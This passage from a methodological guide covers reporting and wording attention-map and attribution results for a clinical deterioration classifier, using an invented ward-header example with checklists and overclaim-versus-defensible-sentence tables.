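*Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* (Ali, 2026) found the reverse in a network trained on gene activity in the blood of 76 people. Genes with more attention tended to rank lower by SHAP (a correlation of −0.22) and by permutation importance (−0.35), the drop in performance after shuffling a gene's values. None of the top 20 genes by attention were in the top 20 by either other method.

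Ali concluded that attention can suggest hypotheses but needs independent confirmation. The evidence against attention is weaker than it looks, because the network did not perform significantly better than networks trained on shuffled diagnoses and so may have learned little worth explaining. SHAP and permutation importance also agreed only weakly with each other (0.27). Still, Ali's cautious conclusion would suit the sepsis results better than the one the sepsis researchers drew.

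### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a report should contain, with invented entries for the ward case.

| Item | Entry for the ward case |
|---|---|
| Model version and output explained | Version 2.3, the version that scored the note; probability of deterioration, 0.82 |
| Layers, heads and query position | All 144 heads in 12 layers; classification token |
| Averaging and display | Plain mean; no rescaling, clipping or threshold |
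| Treatment of sinks | Separator shown, with its weight of 0.46 |
| Attribution baseline | Padding tokens in place of the note; 200 steps |
| Removal method and random baseline | Deletion, with 50 random deletions of equal length; substitution of Ward 3's header |
| Seeds | One trained classifier; seed 17 for the random deletions |
| Number of cases | One note |
| Failures and gaps | Two random deletions lowered the score at least as much; "fever" and the other wards untested |

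Most of these items also appear in some form in the ten-item checklist that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes for attribution scores. That checklist includes at least one measure of faithfulness, at least one of stability, and the result of a randomisation check. The 14-item clinical checklist from Brankovic and colleagues adds the purpose of the explanation and a measure of confidence in it. A developer can measure that confidence by training the model several times with different seeds. Neither checklist includes the layers, heads or sinks behind an attention map, so a reader could be unable to reproduce the map from a report that follows only these checklists.

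The entry for failures should list every phrase tested, including those with no effect. A tester who tries 20 irrelevant phrases can expect one to reach a p-value of 0.05 by chance. If the report mentions only that phrase, readers cannot know that the other 19 were tested.

### Wording the conclusion

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives examples of claims from published work that no standard attribution method can support without strong extra assumptions. One is that a feature caused the prediction, and another is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score. An intervention can support a causal claim about the model's output, but not about the patient. The table applies this to the ward case.

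| Overclaim | Defensible sentence |
|---|---|
| "The score is high because the patient has a fever." | "'Fever' received 0.14 of the classification token's attention, averaged over all heads and layers. Its effect on the score is untested." |
| "The model ignores the ward, which received only 3% of the attention." | "Replacing the Ward 7 header with Ward 3's lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.45." |
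| "The header's attribution score is 0.30, so deleting it would lower the risk score by 0.30." | "Integrated gradients ranked the header first, against a baseline of padding tokens. Deleting the header lowered the risk score by 0.41." |
| "The model knows which ward the patient is on and uses this to judge risk." | "A probe read the ward with 94% accuracy, against 52% on a control task. Patching the header's activations lowered the score to 0.47." |
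| "Being on Ward 7 puts this patient at risk." | "The Ward 7 header raised the model's score for this note, compared with Ward 3's. The tests give no evidence about the ward's effect on the patient." |
| "The classifier is biased by ward." | "The header had a large effect in the one note tested. The hospital has not yet measured how common this is." |

The defensible sentences are longer, mainly because they include the comparison. A reader of "The ward mattered" has to guess what the hospital compared the ward with.

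### When to keep the map off the user's screen

In the ward case, the hospital should not show the nurse the attention map. It would focus the nurse on the fever when the hospital already knows that the header had a large effect on the score. A better picture wouldn't solve the problem either, because the nurse mainly needs to know that the score may be unreliable. The hospital should consider suspending the score until it has tested more notes.

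A map should also not be shown if nobody has tested it against the model's behaviour on similar texts, or if the darkest word changes with the averaging rule. In *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, Sardar, Dash and colleagues (2026) warn that busy clinicians may skip a complicated explanation or use it only to confirm what they already think. An attractive heatmap may also lead them to defer to the model and mistake an unstable result for an established mechanism.

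However, developers should not choose what to display by how sensible it looks. Brankovic and colleagues advise showing users only variables that are highly relevant and that they can act on. This keeps the screen simple, but it would hide the most important finding in the ward case, because a form header is neither highly relevant nor something users can act on. Developers should apply the rule only after they have checked what drives the model, and should never use it to remove a warning.

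A serious argument for showing the map anyway is that without it, the nurse has only a number, and the hospital controls what anyone can question. A nurse who saw 0.46 of the attention on a separator might reasonably ask what the model was doing, and so uncover a fault that the developers had missed. Sardar and colleagues note that the World Health Organization treats transparency as a basic principle for AI in healthcare. They also describe a study in which predictions with SHAP explanations and uncertainty scores reduced mismatches between antibiotics and infections by up to half.

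That study offers limited support for attention maps because it used SHAP and because the uncertainty scores may account for much of the benefit. Sardar and colleagues add that no AI system for antimicrobial resistance has completed a prospective trial of whether explanations improve prescribing.

Transparency is a good reason to give people access to the map, but a weaker reason to display it by default. The hospital can keep the full map and the test results on record for auditors and for any clinician or patient who asks. If it keeps using the score, the nurse's screen could instead show a statement that the tests support: "This score depends heavily on the ward named in the form. With Ward 3's header, it would be 0.45."
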